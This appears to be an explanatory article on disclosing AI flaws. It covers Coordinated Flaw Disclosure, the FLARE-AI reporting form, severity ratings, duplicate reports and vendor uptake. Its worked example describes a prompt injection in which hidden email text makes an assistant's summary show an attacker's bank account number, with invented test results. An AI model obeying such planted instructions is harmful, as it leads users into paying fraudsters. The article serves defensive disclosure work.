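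A card like this makes intermittent failures easier to judge, because a reporter can compare the measured failure rate with the rate promised in the card, as in the DEF CON bounty for OLMo. Cattell and colleagues also accept that some failures are serious enough to count even if they happen only once.

The same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and not in another, depending on what each developer has promised. A developer that releases a language model without safeguards can declare prompt injection out of scope. If another company builds an email assistant on that model and promises to block planted instructions, a successful injection is a flaw in the assistant. Judging each product by its own developer's promises avoids some of the argument over whether a CVE belongs to the model or the application.

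To report a flaw, a person submits sample inputs, the outputs the system should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour breaks a promise that is in scope. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The vendor can show the panel confidential data, for instance to prove that the reporter chose unrepresentative samples. Once the vendor accepts a report, software would rerun the samples regularly, because the problem could return in a later version of the model.

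A vendor could try to avoid reports by describing its product's purpose very narrowly. Cattell and colleagues therefore suggest a "common use" clause, which would bring a purpose into scope if enough people use the product for it, even if the vendor never intended it. They don't specify how many people would be enough. The clause would make it harder for the maker of an email assistant to say that nobody should use it to summarise invoices. But the vendor could still write that summaries may contain errors, and then treat a false account number as an expected error. The panel would have to decide whether a general disclaimer covers text that an attacker planted.

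The panel's members might come from the outside experts who audit AI systems. Cattell and colleagues expect vendors and reporters to settle most cases between themselves, which would leave few for the panel. But judging reports was laborious at the DEF CON bounty, which tested the process, so even a modest number of appeals could take a lot of work.

### FLARE-AI

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure deals with one vendor at a time, but many jailbreaks and other flaws affect several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Some of the same researchers have since built FLARE-AI, an online form that produces one report for many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced it in July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They say that filling in separate forms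 for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

The reporter starts by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers to the other two questions determine which later questions appear. There are six required fields:

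- an identifier for the reporter, though contact details are optional;
- the AI system;
- the type of flaw;
- a description;
- the kinds of impact;
- the date and time.

A reporter who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, test statistics, the people affected, the policy the behaviour may violate, and whether the reporter plans to publish.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing the form. Developers said that to investigate a report, they need to know the model's name and version, any special mode such as extended thinking, and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. These details would help a triager avoid Gray Swan's mistake of testing models with the wrong thinking setting.

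At the end, the reporter can download a machine-readable file and choose who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the answers and can convert the report into formats for the CVE Program, AVID and CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a reporter can send it to the university's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC and can then coordinate a response among the affected vendors. But at launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

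### An example report

Suppose hidden text in an email makes an assistant's summary show the attacker's bank account number instead of the supplier's. The harm depends on whether the reader pays the attacker. The table uses invented test results to show how a researcher might report this flaw.

| Information | Example entry | Place in FLARE-AI | Place in a CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Email assistant, November version, used on the website | System details | Product and version |
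| Behaviour | The summary shows the attacker's account number | Description | Description |
| Broken promise | The vendor says summaries reflect the email's contents | Possible policy violation | Free text |
| Success rate | 40 of 100 attempts | Test statistics | Free text |
| Context | New mailbox, no earlier chats, default settings | Steps to reproduce and evidence files | Free text or a linked page |
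| Action before the attack | The user clicks "Summarise" | User interaction, in the CVE-compatible fields | CVSS vector, if there is one |
| Action after the attack | 10 of 50 test readers would have paid the attacker | Free text | Free text |
| Severity | High for an individual, moderate for society | Separate ratings | CVSS score, if there is one |

The success rate and the readers' behaviour are the most useful additions. If 40% of attempts work and 20% of readers would pay, about 80 of every 1,000 exposures lead to a payment. This estimate is rough because the invented test had only 50 participants. The true share of readers who would pay could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which gives about 45 to 130 victims per 1,000 exposures.

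A CVE record can contain these numbers in its description, but software can't easily find them there or compare them between records. FLARE-AI has a better place for the success rate. It also has a field for how common a flaw is, with values such as "uncommon". Readers could easily confuse this with the success rate, but an attack might work on most attempts and still affect few people.

Neither format has a dedicated field for the share of people who act on a false output. Most researchers couldn't fill one in without running an experiment with volunteers, so the field should be optional, and the vendor could add an estimate later from its own tests. Even an entry of "unknown" would help, because the person rating the flaw would then know that nobody has measured this part of the risk.

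The same report could go through Coordinated Flaw Disclosure with little change. The vendor's promise about summaries would become the main issue, and the 100 attempts would show that the failure was systematic. The readers' behaviour wouldn't affect whether the flaw was valid, but it would help the vendor decide how quickly to fix it.

### Severity without a shared scale

FLARE-AI originally had one severity rating. Longpre and colleagues split it after researchers pointed out that some problems look minor for each person but become serious when millions encounter them. One example is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

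The split is sensible, but it doesn't give recipients a common scale. Longpre and colleagues don't define moderate or high harm to society, so two reporters could easily rate the same flaw differently. Their published sample report also contains only one severity value, "high", without indicating whether it means harm to individuals or to society.

Longpre and colleagues also want to use a report's severity to fill in CVSS metrics. This is risky because many combinations of metric values produce a High score, so the rating alone doesn't show which combination is correct. Filling in the user interaction metric also reopens the dispute over what counts as interaction. Recipients would do better to keep the success rate and other test results and calculate their own ratings from them.

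### Duplicates and unclear boundaries

Making reports easier to send will probably produce more duplicates. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that people might submit many versions of one flaw with slightly different prompts. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of looking for identical text. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports. This protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but each recipient has to look for duplicates separately.

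Every report has its own identifier, so two companies can tell when they have received copies of the same one. The identifier doesn't show when two people have independently reported the same flaw. Recipients should count these duplicates before merging them, since more people are probably encountering a flaw with 20 independent reports than a flaw with one.

It is also hard to tell whether two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness or need separate defences. A practical test is to defend against one and see whether the other still works. The automatic retesting that Cattell and colleagues propose would make this fairly easy, but the vendor would need to compare the prompts' success rates, because a partial fix might lower one much more than the other.

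The terminology causes similar problems. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The difference is that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. FLARE-AI's test is instead whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, but most flaws meet that test, including invented package names.

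### Voluntary uptake

FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it can't make a company fix the flaw or even reply. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination rather than for complying with laws such as the EU AI Act. Vendors would have to do more under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which would require them to publish detailed cards and give outsiders a say in disputes. Companies that want to avoid awkward reports have a reason not to join.

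Vendors have some reasons to take part. A standard report with the right version and settings is easier to investigate than a screenshot on social media, and a warning about a jailbreak of a competitor's model may help them find the same weakness in their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on FLARE-AI's design, but that doesn't commit them to fixing what people report through it.

No one has published figures on how many people have used FLARE-AI to report flaws or how many of those flaws companies have fixed. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and these tests exposed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effects on reporting and triage to future research. Because FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports, that research will depend on recipients publishing how many they receive and how long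 fixes take.
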